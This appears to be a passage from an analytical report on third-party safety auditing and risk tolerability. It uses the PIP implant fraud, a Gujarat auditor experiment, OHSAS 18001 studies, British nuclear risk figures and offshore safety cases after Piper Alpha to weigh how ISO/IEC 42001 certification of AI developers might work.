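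PIP had approval for one type of silicone and used another, so the problem was not a lax criterion. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the switch. Her check compares purchases with production. A factory that makes 10,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each should have bought about three tonnes of the approved gel. An auditor who reads only the quality manual and the production procedures will not notice that the purchases are missing.

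Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Two German courts rejected the claim. The appeal court considered regular announced visits enough when nobody had reason to suspect the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the medical devices directive required.

The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through business records. It had some, but not unlimited, discretion over how to inspect. Once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had what the court called a duty to be alert. It had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations, which included suspending or withdrawing the certificate where appropriate.

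This duty is weak because it depends on evidence the assessor may never look for. TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to examine the PIP records that could have raised suspicion. A duty to examine records at random would not have depended on suspicion, though it would also have placed some burden on every honest manufacturer.

The court also held that the notified body's involvement was meant to protect patients, but the directive did not give them a right to compensation from a careless assessor. National law decided whether they had one, though it could not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice.

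National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to PIP's victims in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. A French appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015. After the EU ruling, France's highest civil court quashed the appeal decision in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Germany's Federal Court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

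An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could miss the same kind of deception. Alder might show her safety tests for each release while deploying a different, untested version of the model. The counterpart of PIP's invoices would be the logs that record which version was tested and which one customers used. ISO/IEC 42006 lets an auditor ask for such records but does not require her to examine them in every audit.

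### Auditors whom the client does not choose

PIP is a single case, and even a careful assessor can miss a fraud. There is better evidence on what happens when companies choose their auditors from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays a private firm to produce it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a different arrangement. The paper notes that certification to ISO 14001, ISO's environmental management standard, has the same conflict of interest.

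Gujarat already had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to be technically qualified and reapproved every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

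The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each treated plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

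Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal standard. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower readings would. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points less likely to make a false report, a fall of 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared the same firm's work in the two groups, so it did not simply reflect better firms joining the scheme.

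The treated plants also cut their average pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest auditor reported them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. A certification scheme that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less.

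Honest auditing was also easier to enforce in Gujarat than in ISO certification, because the state had set a numerical limit for each pollutant and a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. Nobody can remeasure the quality of a management system so directly. Independent assignment would probably make an auditor more willing to report that Alder had broken its 3% limit. It would not change the limit itself, because Gujarat's auditors were checking plants against a standard that neither they nor the plants had chosen.

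### Injury rates at certified workplaces

The best argument for certification is that certified workplaces have fewer accidents, but this may be partly because safe companies are more likely to apply. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate this selection effect from the effect of certification itself for OHSAS 18001, the standard on which ISO 45001 is based. They combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

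They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, a clear selection effect. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), a certifier's summary of an earlier version of the research, each additional injury or illness went with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard in the next two years. A certificate can therefore help a buyer identify safer workplaces even if certification itself does not reduce injuries.

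To estimate improvement, Viswanathan and colleagues paired each certified workplace with uncertified ones that had looked equally likely to seek certification. They then compared how injuries changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, two similar factories might each start with 50 injuries a year, and some years later the certified one has 36 and the other has 45. Because injuries fell at both, the method attributes to certification only the gap between 36 and 45, which is 20%. The study's actual estimate was also a 20% reduction in injury and illness cases, and 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

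This method controls for differences the researchers could observe and for any that stay constant over time. It cannot rule out that a new manager both applied for the certificate and, for separate reasons, made the factory safer.

Danish evidence is less favourable. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the workplaces that later certified already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, the gap was almost the same, at 15%. These workplaces may have been safer all along, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit, in which case certification had some effect that the before-and-after comparison does not capture.

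Both studies found that certified workplaces are safer on average, but only the American one found that certification makes them safer afterwards. The Danish study focused on severe accidents, while the American estimate covers all injuries and illnesses. The American result is encouraging, but it would be rash to assume that certification prevents the rarest and worst accidents to the same extent.

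Certification has benefits besides any reduction in injuries. A company has to write down its criteria, name the people who accept the remaining risk and keep records that investigators can use later. An outside auditor reads those records at least once a year and can require the company to correct its failures. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found that certified workplaces reported more systematic safety work than uncertified ones, although the workplaces rated themselves.

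Auditing can also shift attention towards what is easy to audit. In *Making work environment auditable*, Hohnen and Hasle found that certified safety systems in Denmark struggled with complex problems in the working environment even when they complied with the standard, and that certification changed which topics the systems addressed. This matters more if public inspectors do fewer inspections. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*, by Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, describes a 2001 law that exempted certified firms from the state's initial inspection. In practice, this left inspection to certifiers unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness.

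Researchers can measure the effect of certification on injuries because injuries are common, but the hospital attacks that worry Alder and Birch are too rare to study this way. If Alder had a 2% chance of an attack each year, it would have an 82% chance of no attack in ten years. Birch, at 0.4% a year, would have a 96% chance. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which of them was safer, or whether certification had helped either.

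## British nuclear regulation: numbers published by the regulator

Serious nuclear accidents, like the hospital attacks that worry Alder and Birch, are too rare for an accident-free record to be strong evidence of safety. British regulators therefore look at a plant's calculated risk, and since 1988 they have published figures for how much risk is too much. Operators do not have to adopt these figures. They write their own criteria, as a company certified to ISO 45001 does, but an inspector with legal powers to stop the plant then compares the plant's risk with the regulator's figures.

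### From the Sizewell B inquiry to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*

The figures came from a dispute about one power station. In the early 1980s the state-owned electricity generator wanted to build a type of reactor new to Britain at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast, and the government held a long public inquiry. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired it, recommended that HSE, then the nuclear safety regulator, publish guidelines on the risks it considered tolerable. HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

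HSE divided risk into the familiar three regions. It regarded the top one as unacceptable except in special circumstances and the bottom one as broadly acceptable. In 2001, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE extended the scheme to all workplace hazards. It set the upper boundary at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both.

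These are yearly figures, so the risk accumulates over time. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper boundary would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. Someone who lived next to a plant for 80 years at the boundary for the public would have about a 0.8% chance of dying because of the plant.

HSE based its boundaries on risks that people already faced. One in 1,000 was roughly the highest risk that any sizeable group of British workers faced, and HSE made the public's limit ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which became a separate body in 2014, still uses the same boundaries. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) explains that inspectors should compare the boundaries with a realistic estimate of a plant's risk, because the scheme is based on real industrial data. A deliberately pessimistic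 estimate would make the plant look worse than the industries from which HSE drew the figures.

### The Safety Assessment Principles

Inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles to judge operators' safety cases. The 1992 edition gave an upper figure for each kind of risk, called the basic safety limit, and a lower one, called the basic safety objective. The 2006 edition renamed the upper figure the basic safety level, which is a better name because a plant can lawfully operate above it.

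In July 2026 ONR published a draft of a new edition, which replaces the basic safety objective with a "regulatory focus level". ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) set a deadline of 18 September for comments and promised the final text in December. The new edition was still a draft in early December. It contains these figures, among others, for accidents that release radiation:

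| Risk | Basic safety level | Regulatory focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accidents that give someone off the site 0.1 to 1 millisievert | 1 a year | 1 in 100 years |
| Accidents that give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |

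A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, and the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. Between the second and third rows of the table, the draft lowers the permitted frequency tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose, with no extra penalty for larger doses beyond this proportional reduction. The Hong Kong line for accidents with many deaths uses the same ratio.

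The figure for 100 or more deaths counts people on and off the site, including those who die of cancer years later. It is much stricter than HSE's criterion for an accident that kills 50 or more, under which a frequency of up to once in 5,000 years is tolerable. But it sets the same limit for an accident that would kill 100 people as for one that would kill 100,000.

For the worst accidents, ONR also wants more than a calculated frequency. Operators should show that any sequence of events leading to a large or early release of radiation is "practically eliminated". They can do this by showing that the sequence is physically impossible. Otherwise they need both probability calculations and engineering arguments to show, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

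Renaming the lower figure from "objective" to focus level changes what inspectors do with it. Once a plant's risk is credibly estimated to be below that level, inspectors should not ask for further improvements. ONR (2026) says in its consultation document that the levels are not targets for operators and only show where it will direct its attention. The old name could easily suggest that every plant should reach the lower figure.

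### What the law requires

ONR acknowledges that its risk framework "has no legal status" and does not in itself give inspectors a basis for recommending particular actions. The framework helps them decide where to look and when to consider enforcement. The legal test is ALARP, under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) says that no court has given authoritative guidance on which factors to weigh when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, so ONR judges each case separately.

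Limits on radiation dose, by contrast, are law, and employers must meet them whatever the expense. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 normally limit a worker's dose to 20 mSv a year and a member of the public's to 1 mSv. Under a common rule of thumb in radiation protection, the chance of fatal cancer is about 5% for every 1,000 mSv, so 20 mSv carries a risk of about one in 1,000 and 1 mSv a risk of about one in 20,000. The legal limits are therefore close to HSE's upper boundary for workers and below its boundary for the public.

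Under the 2026 draft, operators should also have their own criteria. These may match ONR's figures but need not, and ONR lets each operator choose the measures that suit its plant. To this extent, the arrangement resembles ISO/IEC 42001.

Suppose a reactor operator sets a lax criterion, accepting a yearly risk of death of one in 5,000 for its nearest neighbour, and calculates in its safety case that the risk is exactly that size. The operator has met its own criterion, but an ONR inspector would still compare the risk with the basic safety level of one in 10,000 and conclude that it is unacceptable. Alder's auditor thought a 3% limit reckless but had no other figure to compare it with.

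ONR's power to reject a safety case comes from the licensing system. No one may operate a nuclear installation in Great Britain without a licence from ONR, and the standard licence carries 36 conditions, one of which requires an adequate safety case. Breaching a condition is an offence punishable by an unlimited fine or prison. ONR can also refuse the licence, withhold consent for a particular step or prohibit an activity. An operator who disagrees can argue in court that it has done all that is reasonably practicable, and the court would apply the statute rather than ONR's figures.

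An ONR figure can become a strict limit if another part of government adopts it. National planning policy for new nuclear stations includes ONR's criterion for how many people may live nearby. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes the calculation. The developer counts the population in one-kilometre bands out to 30 kilometres, weighting nearer residents more heavily. The weighted total must stay below the equivalent of 1,000 people per square kilometre around the site and 5,000 in any 30-degree slice. A site that exceeds either limit fails, whereas the minister can balance the policy's other factors against one another. The law firm criticises the science behind the test but accepts that a fixed benchmark gives developers certainty.

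### A plant above the basic safety level

Suppose an operator has a fuel store built in the 1960s. A new safety review puts the yearly chance of an accident killing the most exposed neighbour at one in 5,000, twice the basic safety level. ONR does not close the store automatically. Its inspectors first ask whether any further safety improvement is reasonably practicable. If better filters would cut the risk within months at a modest price, the operator has to fit them.

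Suppose the filters bring the risk down only to one in 7,000, and the lasting solution is a new building that will take eight years. Under the 2026 draft, the operator may continue only if it can demonstrate that no other reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors should also seek a clear plan for reducing the risk as soon as reasonably practicable. If the operator cannot provide these, ONR should consider shutting the store or restricting operations there.

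A plant can therefore operate for years at a level of risk that ONR calls unacceptable. This is easier to justify for a fuel store, where closing the building would leave the fuel inside, than for a reactor, which the operator can shut down.

Moving the fuel may also increase the risk temporarily. If workers have to break into the old containment, the neighbour's risk might rise to one in 1,000 for the year of the work and then drop to one in a million. Averaged over 20 years, that is about one in 20,000 a year, well below the basic safety level. Under the draft, the operator cannot rely on this average alone and has to justify the dangerous year itself, with ways to reverse the work if something goes wrong and perhaps extra emergency arrangements. Inspectors should be wary of an operator who keeps extending the deadline.

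The allowance for plants above the level is meant for existing installations, some of which were designed to older standards. ONR's draft also treats a proposal to operate above the level as unacceptable, and older standards cannot justify an exception for a new design. ONR assesses reactor designs before construction, when changes are easiest to make.

### Who calculates the risk

The operator produces the risk estimate, usually through a probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people into a frequency for each kind of accident. Inspectors examine a sample of the work, in a depth that depends on the hazard. They do not always demand a detailed calculation, but they need enough information to judge for themselves how the risk compares with the regulator's figures.

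The estimated risk to a neighbour depends on the analyst's assumptions about where the hypothetical person lives, what the weather is like and whether an evacuation would work. ONR tells its inspectors that weather data should suit the site and that claims about emergency measures need proper justification. Unlike the Dutch state, it does not require one software package for every site. Two competent analysts might therefore reach different figures for the same plant, and the inspector has to judge which is more credible.

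ONR accepts that severe, rare accidents leave little experience to learn from. Where the hazard is high or the risk is poorly understood, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself, asking how much radioactive material is present and how many independent barriers contain it, even if the calculated accident frequency is low.

ONR does not use the numerical framework for deliberate attacks. It reasons that numerical risk estimates do not suit an intelligent adversary, who plans and adapts. Its security inspectors consider the state's assessment of current threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and what an attack could do. Alder's 2% estimate is the kind of figure ONR avoids, because it gives the chance that a criminal will choose to misuse a product. A regulator that copied ONR's approach to AI would need another way to judge such risks, though it could still use numbers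 for accidents.

### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also chose figures without direct legal force, issuing its 1986 safety goals in a policy statement rather than a binding rule. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the total risk of death from other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a five in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the first goal works out at about one in two million a year. That is 200 times stricter than ONR's basic safety level, but the NRC's goal is for the average neighbour, while ONR's figure is an upper boundary for the most exposed person. ONR's focus level of one in a million is a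 closer match.

American operators must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle that ONR considers essentially the same as the British test. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish this requirement and rely on dose limits, as CAI's *Longtime radiation safety rule 'ALARA' on the chopping block* (2026) reports. The limit for the public would stay at 0.1 rem (1 mSv) a year, the same as in Britain. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Rebecca Chin, who co-chairs a nuclear advisory committee in Duxbury, Massachusetts, objects that the existing limits do not protect the most vulnerable. If the NRC goes ahead, an American operator could stop reducing a neighbour's dose at 1 mSv a year, while a British operator would still have to look for reasonable ways to lower it.

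### The charge that Britain is too cautious

British ministers have moved in a similar direction, though less far. In 2025 the government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator, how to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. The taskforce made 47 recommendations in November. Its main complaint was that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted, according to *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), an article by ONR in Innovation News Network.

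The taskforce criticised, among other things, how inspectors and operators used the published figures. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government agreed that the nuclear sector's interpretation of "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" had become too cautious. Its example was ONR's objective of 0.02 mSv a year for the public, which is less than a hundredth of the average person's dose from all sources. The government argued that this figure led regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

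The claim of no benefit is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to keep the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each extra unit of dose adds the same risk, even at low doses. On that model, cutting the annual dose to each of 1,000 neighbours from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv would prevent about one death every 250 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, as in the chemical store example, the benefit is about £8,000 a year. A safety upgrade costing tens of millions of pounds would be grossly disproportionate to that benefit, so an operator could refuse it under the existing law. The more convincing criticism is that operators and inspectors treated an objective as compulsory.

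In its draft, ONR addresses part of this criticism by raising the lower figure for annual dose in normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv for the public, and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv for employees on a site who do not work directly with radiation. ONR says that for the public figure it considered potential doses around nuclear sites, existing and modern designs, and how accurately instruments can measure doses in practice.

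The change makes the draft inconsistent. By the 5% rule of thumb, 0.02 mSv a year carries a risk of about one in a million, which is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, and the new figure of 0.1 mSv carries about one in 200,000. Yet the draft still puts the boundary at one in a million and describes its focus levels as marking it. ONR could reasonably decide that risks of one in 200,000 do not deserve its inspectors' time, but that would not make them negligible under HSE's framework.

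Ministers also plan to change the law behind the figures. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the taskforce wanted to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of simple proportion. A Supreme Court judgment in 2011 gave this some support by calling gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. The government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. The company deciding whether to spend £100,000 moving its chemicals for a benefit of £40,000 would probably have to pay under the present test, but might not under the taskforce's.

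Responses to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce have been mixed. ONR (2025) welcomed its findings. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the Chancellor in September 2026 that the regulator could be more agile and still "unwavering on safety". The taskforce's own interim report gives its critics some support, because it found that the existing system was generally effective in securing safety. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object more strongly in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argue that the government has relied on assumptions instead of evidence, played down safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper alternatives. They also suspect that the cost of sustaining Britain's nuclear submarine industry is a less visible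 motive.

Recommendations 6 to 8 cover how tolerable risk is defined and applied, but 39 Essex Chambers' *GOING NUCLEAR* reports that the public controversy centred on recommendations 11, 12 and 19.

### Who should be able to change the figures

HSE, and later ONR, have been able to revise their own figures without a vote in Parliament. ONR consults the public first, but it decides what to do with the responses. The legal dose limits are harder to change, because ministers would have to amend the regulations.

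The summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argues that the government, "not individual regulators", must define the national standard for tolerable risk. There is a good case for this, because how much risk the public should bear is a value judgement, and voters can remove ministers but not inspectors. The case against is that the same ministers want the plants built for their energy plans, which gives them a reason to find the risk tolerable. They also intend to give ONR a statutory objective to further growth, climate and national security goals.

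The government asked an independent expert panel to define the risk terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026, and expects regulators to adopt the panel's advice as appropriate. Ministers say they will take further action if the result does not satisfy them. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue. ONR published its draft without the panel's findings and intends to update the risk framework when it receives them, so the figures in the December edition may soon change.

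The government also plans a Nuclear Commission with power to settle disputes that regulators cannot resolve. Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform* notes that the taskforce suggested a wider remit, including defining acceptable levels of risk, along with secondary duties to promote speed and cost-effectiveness. The government's plan does not expressly give the Commission the job of setting risk limits.

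## British offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

British nuclear inspectors work with a long table of published figures. HSE, which took over regulating offshore oil and gas safety in 1991, published far fewer figures for that industry and expected operators to set most of their own criteria. An operator still cannot lawfully run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

Britain's offshore safety case regime followed the world's worst offshore accident. In July 1988 condensate, a light and highly flammable hydrocarbon, leaked on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha and exploded. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992), by Pape, the head of safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, describes how the fires burst high-pressure gas pipelines, which fed the flames until much of the platform fell into the sea. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers. Most died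 in the accommodation block, where fumes suffocated them. Pape thought that many could have lived if they had trusted the block to shelter them for a known time and had a protected escape route.

### Lord Cullen on acceptance standards

The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. The government accepted all 106 recommendations. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen considered many existing rules unduly restrictive because they imposed solutions instead of objectives. He wanted the law to set broad goals and each operator to work out how to meet them. The operator would state the performance standards, and how it would monitor them, in its safety management system, so to that extent Cullen left the criteria to the operator.

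Cullen was more demanding about the refuge, a protected place where people can gather in an emergency, decide what to do and prepare to leave. On most platforms it is the accommodation block. He recommended that operators use quantified risk assessment (QRA), which estimates the frequency and severity of accidents, to show "that the acceptance standards have been met" for the refuge, escape routes and lifeboats.

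The recommendation does not specify who should set those standards. According to Pape, HSE would suggest the first criteria for the refuge, and companies would later set their own.

*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) reports that Cullen wanted tough standards because they would be one of the main pressures on the industry to improve. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, was responding to companies that wanted to negotiate everything case by case, with no minimum standards. *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, a Glasgow professor's article in The Independent, recalls that operators began to challenge the refuge requirement almost as soon as Cullen's report came out.

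Cullen also insisted that safety cases require the regulator's formal acceptance. Chemical plants on land had submitted safety reports since the 1980s, but HSE did not formally accept or reject them. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then give no verdict on it, and that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they live beside the hazard and cannot easily get away.

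### Three sets of regulations

The first Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations date from 1992. According to HSE's *Marine risk assessment* (2002), a guide that DNV wrote for the regulator, an operator had to demonstrate that its management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law and that it had arrangements for auditing that system. It also had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, had evaluated the risks, and had taken or would take measures to reduce them to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable.

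Companies already running platforms had until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted, according to an interim evaluation by HSE. The 2005 regulations replaced the first set in April 2006 and kept Cullen's central idea. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union adopted a directive on offshore safety in response. Britain implemented it in 2015 with a third set of regulations, which cover the territorial sea and the continental shelf. The 2005 regulations now apply only in internal waters, such as estuaries.

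*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) also require companies to have a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. Under the schedules, the policy must address the responsibility of the company's officers for keeping it suitable and working.

Acceptance has a narrow legal meaning. In the 1992 draft it meant that HSE had notified the operator that it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety" in the document. HSE did not certify that the platform was safe, and the operator kept full responsibility for safety. HSE's judgement still went further than that of an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, who checks whether a company has followed its own scheme, because HSE had to be satisfied that the operator's argument about the particular platform was good enough.

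### The benchmarks for the refuge and for individual workers

Under HSE's first criterion for the refuge, the risk of failure had to be ALARP, and HSE generally expected it to be below one in 1,000 a year. "Failure" meant that conditions inside became deadly before people had time to assemble, assess the situation, control it if possible, and evacuate. HSE set the minimum time for all this at one hour. An operator had to show that an hour was enough for its own platform or choose a longer time, and HSE would want a very stringent justification for a shorter one.

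A platform with a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing its refuge in an emergency has about a 2.5% chance of losing it over 25 years of operation. That would be a high risk to accept for a single platform, which may be why HSE treated the one in 1,000 figure as a benchmark and kept ALARP as the basic criterion.

The benchmark appeared in guidance, so it never bound operators as a regulation would, and HSE meant it to be temporary. *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*, a later HSE research report, instead describes a requirement for each refuge to have a defined performance standard for surviving a major accident, and guidance that focuses on whether the refuge will last long enough for people to act or plan an evacuation.

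For individual workers, HSE relies on its general boundary of one in 1,000 a year. In *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, a report for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Vinnem (2021) gives upper limits for average individual risk offshore of one in 1,000 for new installations and one in 10,000 for existing ones. Vinnem probably reversed the two, because improving a design on paper costs far less than rebuilding a working platform, and Pape expected new designs to be safer for that reason.

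Vinnem also points out that the British regulations, unlike the Norwegian ones, do not require operators to set risk criteria. HSE nevertheless told operators in 1992 that it would expect a safety case to include the company's own criteria for judging its QRA results and, where appropriate, its method for weighing costs against benefits. HSE did not intend to write general criteria itself, though it thought a consensus might emerge from the first round of cases.

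### A platform under the limit whose case can still fail

Suppose 100 people live on a platform at any one time, and each worker spends half the year on board. The operator calculates that its most exposed worker has a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying each year. It expects the refuge to fail once in 2,000 years and 40 people to die when it does. The worker's risk and the refuge's failure rate are both below HSE's benchmarks.

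During the analysis, an engineer proposes faster dampers that would shut the ventilation intakes before smoke could enter. They would cut the frequency of failure to once in 5,000 years and cost £600,000. The platform has 15 years left to run, so the expected number of deaths averted is

40 × (1/2,000 − 1/5,000) × 15 = 0.18.

At £2 million for each death prevented, the dampers are worth £360,000. The operator rejects them because they cost more than that and the platform is already under the limit.

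Neither reason is enough. The dampers cost about 1.7 times their benefit, which is below the factor of three that HSE's nuclear inspectors used as a starting point for workers, so the cost is not obviously grossly disproportionate. As Barrell explains, the burden of proof lies with the dutyholder. The operator has shown that its risk is below one in 1,000, but it also had to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further. HSE could refuse to accept the case until the operator fits the dampers or commits to doing so.

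Vinnem notes that the British rules require much fuller records of risk reduction than the Norwegian ones, including the measures a company considered and rejected. HSE can therefore see what the operator turned down. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Alder's auditor has no comparable ground for objecting to a rejected safeguard.

The dampers would reduce one worker's yearly risk by only about one in 17,000, so the case for them rests mostly on the chance that 40 people will die in a single accident. HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) therefore tells staff to consider societal risk as well as individual risk when they apply the test of gross disproportion.

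As in most ALARP decisions, established good practice may matter more than the calculation. If similar platforms already had fast dampers, the operator would struggle to justify leaving them out, however it did the calculation.

### What the operator chooses

The operator still has a great deal of control over whether a measure looks worthwhile. Suppose its analysts assume that most people would reach the lifeboats if the refuge failed, so that 10 would die instead of 40. The dampers would then be worth £90,000 and would cost nearly seven times that. The operator could now argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate, without having changed anything on the platform.

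The performance standard can have a similar effect. Suppose smoke would make the refuge deadly within an hour once in 2,000 years, and slower fires would do so between 60 and 90 minutes once in 1,000 years. Under a one-hour standard, the slower fires do not count and the refuge meets HSE's benchmark. Under a 90-minute standard, the expected frequency of failure is about once in 670 years and the refuge fails the benchmark. The operator proposes the time but has to show that people could escape within it.

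Companies can also choose which failure rates to use. Pape considered a company's own maintenance records the most relevant source, with industry averages as a fallback, but a badly run platform may have more failures than the average. Average equipment failure rates also include ordinary human mistakes but may not include rare, serious breaches of the rules. A company that uses average data therefore assumes, perhaps without saying so, that its staff will behave as well as everyone else's.

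HSE responded by asking operators to be pessimistic where there was doubt and open throughout. They should set out their assumptions, how uncertain these are and how much the result depends on them, so that inspectors can judge how far to rely on the figures. In the example, an inspector would want to see the result for both 10 and 40 deaths. Pape compared the uncertainty in QRA with that in oil companies' bids for drilling rights, where the winning bid was often double the next highest and might be 10 to 100 times the lowest. Companies routinely make large decisions on uncertain estimates, so uncertainty alone was not a reason to abandon QRA.

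The regime's early results were encouraging, but its use of quantitative risk assessment (QRA) drew criticism. In 1999 HSE commissioned a review of 200 safety cases, which found that formal risk assessment had helped companies concentrate on their more important risks. It also recorded complaints that QRA was too mathematical and that the industry and HSE did not agree well enough on how to use its results. The interim report of 1995 had relied on managers' and workers' accounts of the safety benefits, which are weaker evidence than a fall in major accidents would be. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) argued that the regime had drifted from what Cullen intended.

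### Independent verification of equipment

A safety case may assume that the fire pumps will start when needed. The operator of a fixed platform, or the owner of a mobile rig, has a separate duty to run a verification scheme for such equipment, in which "independent and competent persons" check that safety-critical elements are suitable and stay in good condition. These elements are the parts of the installation that could cause a major accident, prevent one or limit its effects. On the invented platform they would include the ventilation dampers, gas detectors and lifeboats.

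This work is closer to product inspection than to a management-system audit. TÜV Rheinland could certify PIP's quality system for years without testing an implant, but an offshore verifier has to examine the dampers themselves. Before the safety case regime, certifying authorities, mostly the classification societies that inspect ships, checked whether offshore installations were fit for purpose. The newer scheme ties the checks to the hazards of each installation.

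The link to the operator's risk assessment is also a weakness. The assessment should identify the safety-critical elements, so if analysts overlook a way for gas to enter the refuge, the equipment that would stop it may be missing from the list. The verifier judges the equipment and does not decide how much risk is acceptable. HSE's inspectors can examine the verifiers' work when they inspect the operator's arrangements, but HSE's guidance for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, makes the operator or owner responsible for running an effective scheme.

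### Changing a safety case and breaching it

An operator can revise its own safety case, but some revisions need HSE's acceptance before they take effect. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2005) defines a current safety case to include revisions that HSE has accepted and revisions that may take effect without its acceptance. A new telephone number for the control room should not need acceptance, but shortening the refuge's endurance from 90 minutes to an hour probably would. HSE can revise its guidance, as it planned to do with the refuge benchmark, but only new regulations can remove the duty to make risks ALARP.

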